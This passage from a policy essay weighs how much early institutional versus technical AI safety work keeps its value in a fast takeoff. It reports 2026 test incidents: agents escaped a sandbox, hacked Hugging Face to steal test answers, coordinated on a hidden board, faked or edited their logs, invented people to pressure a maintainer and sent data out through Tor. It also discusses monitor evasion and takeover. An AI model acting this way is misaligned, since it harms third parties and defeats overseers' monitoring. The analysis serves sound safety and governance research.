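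Officials thus acted within a day under existing powers and within about six weeks under new ones. A law that took six weeks could still help in a fast takeoff if the takeoff lasted six months and its danger were obvious. Congress also had help from earlier work, because Treasury officials had written an emergency plan for the banks in April 2008. The final law was broad enough to let them change their approach.

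But acting quickly was easier in 2008 for two reasons. The damage showed up in market prices every hour, so few in Congress could doubt that something was badly wrong. Officials also knew roughly what the remedy was, because central banks have lent money in panics since the nineteenth century. Early signs of a dangerous AI system may be hidden inside a company, and experts don't agree on a comparable remedy.

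The old powers had limits too. Federal Reserve officials said they could not legally save Lehman because it lacked adequate collateral. After the crisis, Congress narrowed the power so that the Fed could no longer use it to rescue a single failing company. Still, a broadly worded provision from 1932 was useful 76 years later in a financial system its drafters could not have foreseen.

### When AI agents left their tests in 2026

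In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests, and institutions built for such events faced their first real trial. OpenAI's agents did the best-known damage. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the company had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking and confined the agents to an environment without internet access. The agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 of them found a hidden message board where agents left notes for one another, and that 700 joined the attack.

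Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the break-in and stopped it without help from regulators or anyone else outside the company, and OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own tests until days later, according to the public broadcaster KQED.

California's SB 53 did not require a report of the hack. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said it "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena attribute this to how the law defines a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury up to mass casualties or more than a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Each of these three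 conditions was debatable in this case. If each had a 60% chance of holding, independently, all three would hold about 22% of the time.

Arnold and Llerena object that officials need a report to judge whether the conditions hold. This gap also exists in New York and Illinois, which define a critical safety incident the same way. Arnold and Llerena would have companies report unexpected events and security failures before anyone suffers harm, including events involving models the public can't use. Those models matter most in a fast takeoff, because a company would probably use its best systems internally to speed up its own research.

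SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers submit these through the confidential channel on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. But Johnson (2025) reported for the news site CalMatters that the state's first public report on incidents is not due until 2027 and will not name the models.

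The law did make later action easier. The state attorney general opened an investigation, and legislators had a statute to amend. OpenAI asked California to strengthen it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. But the hearing came more than two months after OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May. If a two-month takeoff had begun then, it would have ended before the danger was discussed at the hearing.

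Outside experts could act faster than legislators, but OpenAI limited what they could examine. METR and Redwood published an investigation in late August. Mission Local reported that they had agreed to examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July and not to assess the company's safeguards or its response. Trained investigators existed, but no law gave them a right to full access.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did better with an incident of its own. AISI grew out of the British government's 2023 taskforce, and it tests the most capable models before and after release. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge that AISI gave to agents with internet access and the developers' safety filters off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6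 Sol took two.

In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour. They later worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind.

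Having a trained team on duty helped. But the agents had been misbehaving since 25 July, and AISI caught them through general security monitoring, not through anything designed to watch the test. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that detecting such incidents afterwards will not be enough, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026).

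AISI also owned the machines, so its staff could switch them off without asking anyone, which they could not do in most emergencies. The incident is good evidence that a government can employ people able to recognize and contain a dangerous agent, but it doesn't show that they could make a company do the same. In every case where someone acted quickly, including the Federal Reserve in 2008, they already had both the job and the authority.

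The incident channel between the United States and China does not yet show whether early institutional work keeps its value. In September, after the summer's incidents, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported the agreement to create it. The channel came too late to help with those incidents, though it may help with the next emergency.

### How preparation goes wrong

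Governments often prepare for the last emergency or for the one they can most easily imagine. Britain's main pandemic plan was for influenza, and the official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. SB 53 has a similar weakness. Its drafters were thinking of mass casualties and models that deceive their developers, and did not foresee a swarm of agents that would steal from another company to pass a test.

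A broader law might have caught the OpenAI incident. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It would have required leading developers to undergo yearly outside audits and be able to shut down their models. Wiener, who has an obvious interest in defending the bill, told Mission Local that it would have covered the incident. An audit might not have found the flaw that the agents exploited, but the bill would at least have given outsiders a regular right to inspect developers.

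SB 1047 would also have become outdated quickly, because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the threshold would have required a new law. Winter and Bullock would instead let an agency define which models count and update the definition, which is faster but gives unelected officials more power.

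Preparation can decay even if it was sound at the start. The United States used many of the masks in its emergency stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced them, so it was short of masks in 2020. AI makes this problem much worse. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder tests, and by 1 December two OpenAI models had solved the hardest one in every run they completed (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI had expected that test to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026).

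A test that stays useful for less than eight months during ordinary progress might stay useful for only weeks in a fast takeoff. The staff who built it keep much more of their value, because they can build another. This is a reason to put more money into people and authority than into any particular threshold or test.

AI agents may also defeat preparations deliberately because, unlike viruses, they can look for weaknesses in the systems that monitor them. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs. At AISI, an agent whose code change drew suspicion edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Monitoring would therefore probably work less well against a capable, misaligned system than evidence from pandemics and bank failures suggests.

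Government powers can also be misused. Winter and Bullock cite a 2026 dispute in which, on their account, the US Department of War appeared to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation, using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. A government might need the same powers to stop a dangerous AI project quickly. Winter and Bullock would prefer governments to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. MIRI accepts that someone might abuse an Off Switch for authoritarian ends, and hopes that careful design and enforcement by many countries would reduce the risk.

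A fast takeoff makes abuse of emergency powers more dangerous because courts and voters have less time to correct it. Suppose an emergency power lowers the chance of an AI takeover by two percentage points but raises the chance that a small group seizes control by one. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the power has half the value it would have without the risk of abuse. If it raised the chance of a seizure by three points instead, it would do more harm than good.

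Finally, officials may have good preparations and not use them. The United States had the world's top preparedness score in 2019. In May 2026 OpenAI had warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and a company's own safety staff may be the only people able to act in time. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in September 2026. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a bill called FRONTIER that would add independent audits, incident reporting and an emergency authority, but a bill loses almost all its value if takeoff begins before it passes.

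### A range for retained value

A rough estimate of how much value early institutional work keeps is the chance that it fits the danger that appears, multiplied by the chance that somebody uses it in time. In a slow takeoff, both chances are close to 100%, because people can correct a bad fit and try again after a late start. In a fast one, they may get only one attempt. A measure with a 70% chance of each keeps about half its value. At 90% each it keeps 81%, and at 60% for fit and 50% for timely use it keeps 30%.

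The ranges below are judgments informed by the cases. They assume that the work is finished before a takeoff that lasts a few months.

| Early work | Share of value kept in a fast takeoff | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trained staff with access to models | 50–80% | They can adapt to a danger nobody foresaw, but may lack authority |
| Broad legal powers already in force | 30–70% | Officials can use them within days, but may hesitate or abuse them |
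| Monitoring, reporting and security | 30–60% | They work continuously, but thresholds age and agents may evade them |
| Drafted and rehearsed emergency measures | 20–60% | They save weeks, but only if somebody has the power to carry them out |
| Working contacts between governments | 10–50% | They are hard to improvise, but there is little evidence for AI |
| Liability and transparency rules | 5–25% | They encourage care beforehand, but most of their value comes from later learning |
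| Bills, court cases and institutions still under construction | 0–10% | Only the people and drafts are likely to be useful in time |

If takeoff lasted days, most of these figures would be far lower, because even prepared officials need time to understand what is happening and agree on a response. Automatic triggers and security that is already in place would keep the most value. If takeoff lasted closer to a year, legislation like that of 2008 would become possible, and the figures in the bottom rows would rise.

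How much of its value a program keeps depends on its mix of projects. If a fifth of the effort goes to work that keeps half of its value and the rest to work that keeps a tenth, the program keeps 18%, close to the sixth that the worked example first assumed. A program made up only of the first kind would keep half. Both invented figures are therefore plausible for different programs, and the people who choose the projects largely decide which one applies.

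The figures could exceed 100%, because in a slow takeoff governments would probably build some of these institutions later anyway, which reduces what early work adds. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that somebody else would have done the same work in time. Early work then adds only a third of its full value in a slow takeoff. If it still achieves half of its full value in a fast takeoff, it is worth 1.5 times as much as in a slow one.

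Other researchers might also have done the technical work later, which would reduce the value of doing it early in a slow takeoff. If both kinds of work lose two thirds of their slow-takeoff value for this reason, and institutional work would otherwise have kept half of its value in a fast takeoff, the best technical share at even odds of a fast or slow takeoff rises from 44% to 64%. If preparation holds up well in a fast takeoff, that is a strong reason to choose it over other institutional work, but a weaker reason to choose it over technical work.

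## Which work has to start now and which can wait

People lose little by delaying an important task if they could do it just as well in five years, and they will know more by then. A less important task may have to start now because it takes eight years. The best division between technical and institutional work therefore depends on when each task does the most good, as well as on how important it is.

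### Reasons to wait and reasons to hurry

In his July 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord called the main reason to wait nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or how to prevent it. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safe may learn that the danger lay elsewhere, that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

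He gave four reasons to hurry:

- **Course setting.** If a field is heading the wrong way, an early correction saves more effort than a late one.
- **Self-improvement.** A person who trains early, or an organisation that fixes its problems early, benefits for longer.
- **Growth.** An hour spent on recruiting people early could produce a hundred hours of work later.
- **Serial depth.** Some work has stages that have to follow one another, as builders can't start a skyscraper's tenth floor before the ninth.

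Ord was least sure about serial depth, because examples from business suggested delays of a couple of years at most. He guessed that early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much as the same work done later. If so, the right kind of early work is worth about a hundred times as much as the wrong kind. He favored building up money, political influence and advocates, because people can redirect these once they see the danger more clearly. He still wanted some early research, mainly to find out whether the danger was real and to win the field academic respect.

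Ord's advice implied that careers should move from movement building to gaining flexible resources to specialist technical work. It relied on a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, which was then at least 25 years away. Ord's median for transformative AI is now 2038, only about 12 years away, so by his reasoning more people should have moved on to specialist work. Waiting does less harm if takeoff is slow, because researchers can study the dangerous systems up close.

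### Cotton-Barratt's formula

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a Future of Humanity Institute report, Cotton-Barratt (2015) applied the neglectedness argument to AI arrival dates and concluded that it gives a reason to do more direct work early. The report compares a case in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years with one in which it arrives in 20 to 70 years.

Nobody knows how hard AI safety is, so Cotton-Barratt assumed that each doubling of the work adds the same amount to the chance of success. An extra unit of work then helps in proportion to 1/r, where r is all the work the problem will receive before the deadline. This gives the relative value, v, of an extra unit aimed at each case:

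v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of each case, and n measures how well today's work fits the problem people will eventually face. Researchers at the institute supplied estimates:

| Ratio | What it compares | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Probability of early and late arrival | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| n(S)/n(L) | How well today's work fits each problem | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
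| r(L)/r(S) | Total work that late and early arrival will receive | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| h(L)/h(S) | Work already done for late and early arrival | 3 | 1–10 |

The first three medians multiply to 3.3, so extra work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable, even though early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

That formula assumes that work done now doesn't attract more work later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes the opposite, that work on each problem grows exponentially from whatever people have already done. If someone adds 1% to the total today, it stays 1% higher, and the gain is the same whenever the deadline comes. Adding 1% is cheaper for the problem that has received less work so far, so:

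v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66

On this model, work for late arrival is 50% more valuable than work for early arrival. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. He concluded that the two kinds of work had broadly similar value and that work for late arrival should mainly try to attract more work. He also tentatively concluded that the field should focus more on early arrival.

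The inputs were too uncertain to support more than that. The lowest estimates in the first three rows give a ratio of 0.12, and the highest give 153. The formula also works for fast and slow takeoffs, but n(S)/n(L) would be closer to 1, because two takeoffs that start in the same year are about equally far away.

### Work that needs calendar time

Cotton-Barratt's r measures the amount of work but not the order in which people have to do it. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes has argued that some progress takes calendar time no matter how many people work on it. If takeoff lasts N years and safety research takes N + 1 years, the research will be late even if N is large.

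Byrnes gave examples of scientific ideas that took decades to win acceptance. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move, but most geologists didn't accept the idea until the late 1960s. Acceptance is slow because people have to refine the arguments, collect evidence and write good textbooks, and some opponents never change their minds. A proof that no AI built by current methods could be safe would be far more useful now than in five years, because governments would still have to accept it and agree on a ban.

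A reader replied that concern about bias in machine learning had become nearly a consensus in about five years. Byrnes agreed that some ideas spread quickly, and that mathematicians often accept a new proof within months. But he wanted AI safety to become like bridge safety, with established practices that everybody follows and the law requires, and he didn't think work on bias had reached that point. Another reader noted that scholars of bias had found posts throughout a presidential administration within those five years. Governments may therefore hire a field's experts well before the field has agreed on its practices.

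AI can shorten a project only where the project can go faster. If people would need T years, w of those years can't be hurried, and AI does the rest s times as fast, then:

Time needed = w + (T − w)/s

If a four-year project includes one year of work that can't be sped up, it takes 1.3 years when AI does the rest ten times as fast, and still just over a year when AI does the rest a hundred times as fast. If only two months can't be sped up, the project takes under seven months at ten times the speed. Work has to begin before takeoff if the part that can't be sped up takes longer than the takeoff itself, even if the total amount of work is small.

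Technical work can take years. The US standards agency NIST asked cryptographers in 2016 for encryption that quantum computers couldn't break, and it published its first standards in August 2024. Other experts spent much of that time trying to break the candidates. In 2022, after one candidate called SIKE had survived nearly five years of review, researchers broke it in about an hour on a single processor core. An alignment method may need the same kind of scrutiny before anyone should rely on it. Hardware is slow because it has to be manufactured and installed. The chipmaker TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. An agreement that relied on new chips to show what computations they had run would have to wait until those chips had been made and had replaced the old ones.

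Treaties show how much the delay can vary. Countries negotiated the Law of the Sea Convention from 1973 to 1982, and it took effect in 1994. The Outer Space Treaty took effect 16 months after the first American and Soviet drafts in 1966. Both superpowers wanted it, and the General Assembly had already agreed on many of its principles in 1963. Agreeing on principles early, even without a treaty, can leave much less to do when the need becomes urgent.

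| Work | What is hard to hurry | What AI could speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Technical: a new alignment method | Finding its flaws, and experience of using it | Coding, experiments and some of the attacks |
| Technical: chips that can show how people use them | Building factories and replacing old chips | Design |
| Technical: routine experiments on current models | Very little | Nearly all of it |
| Institutional: a treaty | Negotiation, ratification and trust | Drafting, and tools to check compliance |
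| Institutional: an agency with skilled staff | Recruitment and experience | Some training and analysis |
| Institutional: policy papers and model laws | Very little | Nearly all of it |

Technical and institutional work both include tasks that have to start early and tasks that can wait. A funder who decides only between the two could spend the whole budget on tasks that can wait because AI will soon do them quickly.

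### Opportunities that close early

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) list several opportunities that may be gone before superintelligence can help. They therefore disagree with people who would leave every problem except alignment to a future superintelligence, on the grounds that an aligned one could solve the other problems and a misaligned one would make them irrelevant. They do think some work can wait. Searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon search much faster, and they see little reason to prepare now for nanotechnology, beyond having a few experts.

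Work to prevent a seizure of power can't wait for superintelligence. A small group could use moderately capable AI to take control of a company or country, and the superintelligence that came later would then work for that group. Elections and appointments also follow a schedule that AI can't change. A six-month takeoff that began at a random point in a four-year presidential term would have only a one in eight chance of including the start of a new term, so whoever holds office when it begins will usually still hold office when it ends.

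Another opportunity depends on nobody yet knowing who will reach superintelligence first. The United States and China could each promise that, if they got there first, they would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse think each side would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. For instance, if the value of resources grows with their square root and having everything is worth 1, the guarantee is worth 0.45 and the gamble is worth 0.2. Once one country is clearly ahead, it has little reason to make that promise.

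Early rules can also last a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect countries to make major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and point out that the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. A fast takeoff leaves less time to use these opportunities, so it is a stronger reason for this kind of early work than for institutional work in general.

### Leaving safety research to AI

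AI companies intend to hand much of the remaining safety research to AI. In a February 2026 interview published by 80,000 Hours, Cotra told Wiblin that once AI began to automate AI research, the frontier companies planned to redirect a large share of their AI systems from speeding up that research to protective work. Cotra named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as companies whose safety plans give AI a growing role.

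If the plan works, today's human technical research may add little. McAleese's count of about 600 technical safety researchers implies 3,000 researcher-years over five years. If AI then did the equivalent of 100,000 researcher-years during takeoff, the earlier human work would be about 3% of the total. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes the belief that most of the relevant work will happen at "crunch time", and suggests that some people who hold it may simply lack ideas about what to do now. One researcher who studied how to detect anomalies inside AI models worried that it was the wrong time to do so, because future AI could do much of the work.

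On this argument, people should now concentrate on work that AI can't speed up, such as building law, legitimacy and trust. A law is legitimate partly because the public had time to object to it, and officials come to trust each other over years of dealing with one another. Cotra advised spending the time before the critical period on work with inherently long lead times. In the worked example, if AI labour cuts the value of early technical work in a fast takeoff from 3 to 1, the best share of effort for technical work falls from 57% to 25% at even odds of a fast takeoff.

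The 3% figure assumes that human and AI research add up. They might multiply instead, if what AI can achieve depends on the questions, tests and checking methods that people have prepared. Twice as much groundwork would then produce twice as much useful research during takeoff. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* similarly argues that anyone who wants the plan to work should do a lot of alignment research in advance, partly because confidence that an AI is safe to use is harder to achieve than safety itself. If this effect doubles the value of early technical work in a fast takeoff, from 3 to 6, the best technical share at even odds rises to 80%. Whether AI replaces early research or builds on it can therefore matter more than a large change in the probability of a fast takeoff.

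People may also trust research they can't check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI researchers could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments without trying to deceive anyone. Many alignment tasks have no clear criterion of success, and people judge them poorly. Training also rewards AI for work that people approve of, which makes its mistakes harder to spot than human ones. Even correct results can mislead people who combine them wrongly. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, all three will miss it 0.1% of the time. If half of each test's misses come from the same blind spot, all three will miss it about 5% of the time.

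*Can we safely automate alignment research* is fairly optimistic about automating experimental work, because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. Conceptual work is harder to check, since often people can only evaluate it by thinking about it. But automated experiments could help by testing and improving the AI systems that do the conceptual work.

Safety research may also speed up later than capabilities research, because AI improves fastest where it can safely learn from results. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out that the most direct test of some alignment methods is dangerous, because it means giving a powerful system the chance to seize control. Cotra noted that checking everything AI does also slows the work down, but that not doing so may give AI the power to take over.

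### The AI 2040 roadmap

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) includes a detailed plan for this period, an alignment roadmap by Thomas Larsen and Ryan Greenblatt. *AI 2040* mainly proposes a slowdown that delays superintelligence to about 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. But the roadmap is for Plan C, a worse situation in which a responsible company leads its rivals by only 1 to 12 months and governments don't coordinate a long pause.

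The roadmap has four phases. In the preparation phase, which has already begun, AI is too weak to threaten humanity or transform safety research. This phase ends once AI makes the labour in AI research more than three times as productive. If Cotra is right that researchers at Anthropic work about ten times as fast with AI, it has already ended there. In the second phase, a company following the roadmap gets as much safety research out of its AI as it can while guarding against sabotage. The third phase starts when AI could do all the safety research if it were trustworthy. The company then pauses and uses most of its lead to make sure the AI is trustworthy. In the last phase, it hands control of further AI development to the AI.

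The roadmap predicts that AI will speed up safety research less than AI research overall. One of its estimates for the safety speedup is the overall speedup raised to the power of 0.6. By that estimate, when AI makes AI research labour 3 times as productive, safety research goes about 1.9 times as fast, and at 15 times, about 5 times as fast. Most safety work is harder to check, so AI gets less useful feedback when it learns to do it.

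This is why the roadmap emphasizes tests that people can build beforehand. Researchers would test whether they could keep an AI under control even if it tried to escape, create deliberately misaligned models to practise detecting them, and measure how well AI does research that is hard to check. For example, they might ask an AI to design a rocket without testing any parts, then see whether it flies, or ask it to rediscover unpublished safety research. Building these tests could be most of the difficulty, and a company that began only once its AI was capable enough would spend its few months of lead on them.

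Even with this preparation, Larsen and Greenblatt think the most likely outcome of Plan C is arguably an AI takeover. Geoffrey Irving of Resolution was less pessimistic about the companies' similar plans. He told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that the plans could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

People should therefore start with the technical work that AI will depend on them to do. David Demitri Africa argued in March 2026 that AI was rapidly taking over the execution of alignment research, and that the scarce skill was turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which ones matter. He would invest in senior researchers with good judgement rather than fund people mainly to carry out experiments. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* adds that researchers can already automate many safety procedures that people have designed,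 but it is much more sceptical that current AI can do the research itself.

Institutions could also use AI to draft laws, forecast the effects of policies and help inspectors look for secret AI projects. Larsen and Greenblatt want companies to use some of their AI for tools that help countries verify agreements. But MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that British and American officials working on sensitive matters couldn't easily use the best models available to the public. Governments can change their purchasing rules and train staff now. If they wait until takeoff, AI companies will be getting advice from the best models while the officials who oversee them are still going through procurement.

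### How easily plans can change

One advantage of planning for early dates, according to Delaney, is that people can move from short-term plans to long-term ones more easily than the reverse. The same asymmetry applies to takeoff speed. A team that has prepared for a fast takeoff and learns that it will be slow still has its tests, staff and emergency plans, and can add longer projects. If the team instead planned for a slow takeoff and learns that it will be fast, it may have a half-built institution and no time to finish it.

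The advantage disappears when the steps of the long project have to happen in order. Suppose a treaty needs six years of negotiation, and its supporters spend three years on short-term work first. They will finish in year nine instead of year six, and extra money won't recover much of the delay. If takeoff comes in year eight, they will have lost the treaty by starting with the flexible short-term work. Similarly, if a field would grow by 25% a year, starting it three years late leaves it about half as large at every later date.

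A planner can stay mostly flexible by having a few people start the slow, sequential work early and keeping the rest of the budget for work that can change direction. Negotiating a treaty's principles costs little compared with running an inspection agency, and the 1963 space principles suggest that agreeing on them early could save a lot of time. Ord's flexible resources, such as money and people with general skills, are useful whether takeoff is fast or slow.

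Many research projects don't make clear which part has to come first. The commenter under Ord's essay complained that research on problems other than alignment rarely explains how anyone would solve them in a short time. They thought pausing AI was probably the best answer, but were still looking for others. MacAskill and Moorhouse's work on space suggests that countries could agree not to send probes to settle other star systems for now, or not without wide approval, and decide who should own the galaxy once they have better advice. That agreement would be much simpler than a full system of space law, but countries would still have to negotiate it before anyone could launch.

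## Whether institutional work can slow the takeoff itself

The worked example treats the probability of a fast takeoff as fixed, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord wanted people to push toward a slow takeoff where they could. They expected a slow takeoff to allow more safety work and give competitors time to catch up with the first developer. They weren't sure that having competitors catch up would be better overall, but thought it would keep the balance of power closer to today's and make a single faulty system less dangerous.

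One of their examples was neuromorphic AI, which imitates the workings of the brain. Some safety researchers had argued against it because people would find it hard to understand and control. Cotton-Barratt and Ord pointed out that such a system might also struggle to redesign itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Most current proposals for slowing AI rely on laws and agreements rather than on the choice of AI design.

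### What a change in the odds is worth

Suppose again that there is a 30% chance of a slow takeoff, which humanity would have a 40% chance of surviving, and a 70% chance of a fast takeoff, which it would have a 5% chance of surviving. These invented figures give an overall survival chance of 15.5%.

| Improvement | Gain in the overall chance of survival |
|---|---|
| Move one percentage point of probability from fast to slow takeoff | 0.35 points |
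| Raise survival in a slow takeoff from 40% to 41% | 0.30 points |
| Raise survival in a fast takeoff from 5% to 6% | 0.70 points |

Raising the chance of surviving a fast takeoff by one percentage point adds the most to the overall chance of survival, but it is probably the hardest of the three changes because it means improving the odds by a fifth. Raising the chance of a slow takeoff, or of surviving one, by a point means improving the odds by only 4 or 5%. Adding 0.1 to the log odds of a slow takeoff raises the overall chance of survival by 0.75 points, about the same as adding 0.1 to the log odds of surviving one.

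The value of slowing takeoff depends on how much safer a slow one is. If humanity had a 30% chance of surviving a fast takeoff and a 40% chance of surviving a slow one, shifting one percentage point of probability from fast to slow would raise the overall chance of survival by only 0.1 percentage points. People who think a fast takeoff is nearly hopeless therefore have the most reason to try to prevent one.

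Including this effect can greatly change the best division of effort. Suppose the whole community could move three percentage points of probability from fast to slow takeoff if it worked only on institutions. That would add 1.05 points to the probability of survival and raise the coefficient for institutional work by the same amount. For someone who is 80% sure of a fast takeoff, the best technical share would then fall from 87% to 62%. If the community could move only one point, the share would be 79%.

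### A halt before AI can automate AI research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team, is a detailed proposal for a halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban some AI research.

The limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The coalition would ban training above 10^24 operations and would have to approve and monitor training between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller training runs would not need approval. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so some existing models already exceed the proposed limit. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

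Scher and colleagues would restrict research because better algorithms can make up for fewer chips. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take fewer than 10^24, the proposed limit, in just over four years. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers.

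They want the halt to begin before AI can do much of AI research. Once such systems exist, governments would have to control how people use them as well as how people train new ones, which would require more intrusive inspections. A halt by the United States alone might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both halted but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, it might last a couple of years.

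This proposal mainly changes timelines. It would also slow the takeoff if its conditions for resuming development held. Those conditions might include years of successful alignment research and a cautious development project under international monitoring.

### Limits on the speed of AI research

Ord told Wiblin that he prefers a moratorium to a pause. A pause implies that development will resume automatically, whereas a moratorium stays in force until society finds a compelling reason to lift it. He hasn't decided what the moratorium should limit. Governments could cap AI's capabilities, how much it improves each year, or the computing power that companies use for AI that does AI research.

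A limit on AI research would affect takeoff speed most directly. In the earlier example of accelerating research, five doublings of research ability took 17 months, because better software let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. If a rule kept the total amount of AI research work constant, each doubling would take 1.4 times as long as the one before, instead of 0.7 times, and five doublings would take about five and a half years. A real limit would probably slow takeoff less, because it might restrict how many AI researchers a company runs without restricting how good they are.

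In a July 2026 statement called "Pacing the Frontier," more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, found the word "pacing" vague and proposed a definition in August. Under its definition, the government would identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Companies that passed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff to safety research, defenses against new dangers, or products for customers. Progress could still be much faster than it is today. Companies might accept this more readily than a halt because they could keep selling what they had built. Nobody yet knows where to put the thresholds.

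Enforcing such a limit would be difficult. Inspectors could look for an enormous training run, but AI systems doing research can run on the same chips, in the same building, as those serving customers. IFP therefore recommends building a data center whose activity outsiders can fully verify, and funding verification technology through prizes and government research programs. Much of this is engineering, so slowing the takeoff would need technical as well as institutional work.

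Ord thinks people give up on verification too soon. To reduce their numbers of nuclear bombers during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union sawed bombers in half and left the pieces on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. The two countries that lead in AI could similarly destroy matching numbers of chips. Other options are physical inspections and chips that report their location. Ord still expects an immediate agreement on self-improving AI to be harder to reach than an eventual agreement not to build superintelligence.

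### Whether rivals would hold back together

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared AI companies' situation to a game in which each player does better by racing, no matter what the other does. In a March 2026 essay, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing independently, argued that the incentives may be less destructive than such a game implies.

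Suppose a country expects a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does. If the rival is racing, the country has a reason to race too. But if neither races, the risk might be only 10%. Racing against a rival that is holding back would raise the risk by 40 points, and the country could easily decide that winning isn't worth it. This resembles a stag hunt, in which hunters catch the stag only if all of them cooperate. Each side wants to hold back if it believes the other will, but a country that assumes its rival will cheat may start racing and so give the rival a reason to race. Carlsmith warns that a leader who doesn't believe in the danger might race anyway.

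In June 2026 Anthropic said it would support a pause if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions, as Fortune (2026) reported. It thought that stopping alone would mostly change which company led, according to The Nightly's *Anthropic urges AI pause, sees risk of losing control* (2026).

### The politics of late 2026

President Trump rejected international control of AI at the United Nations on 22 September, although several American AI leaders had recently called for a coordinated slowdown, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Within days, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," named after the administration's preferred term for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue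 amid AI tensions* (2026).

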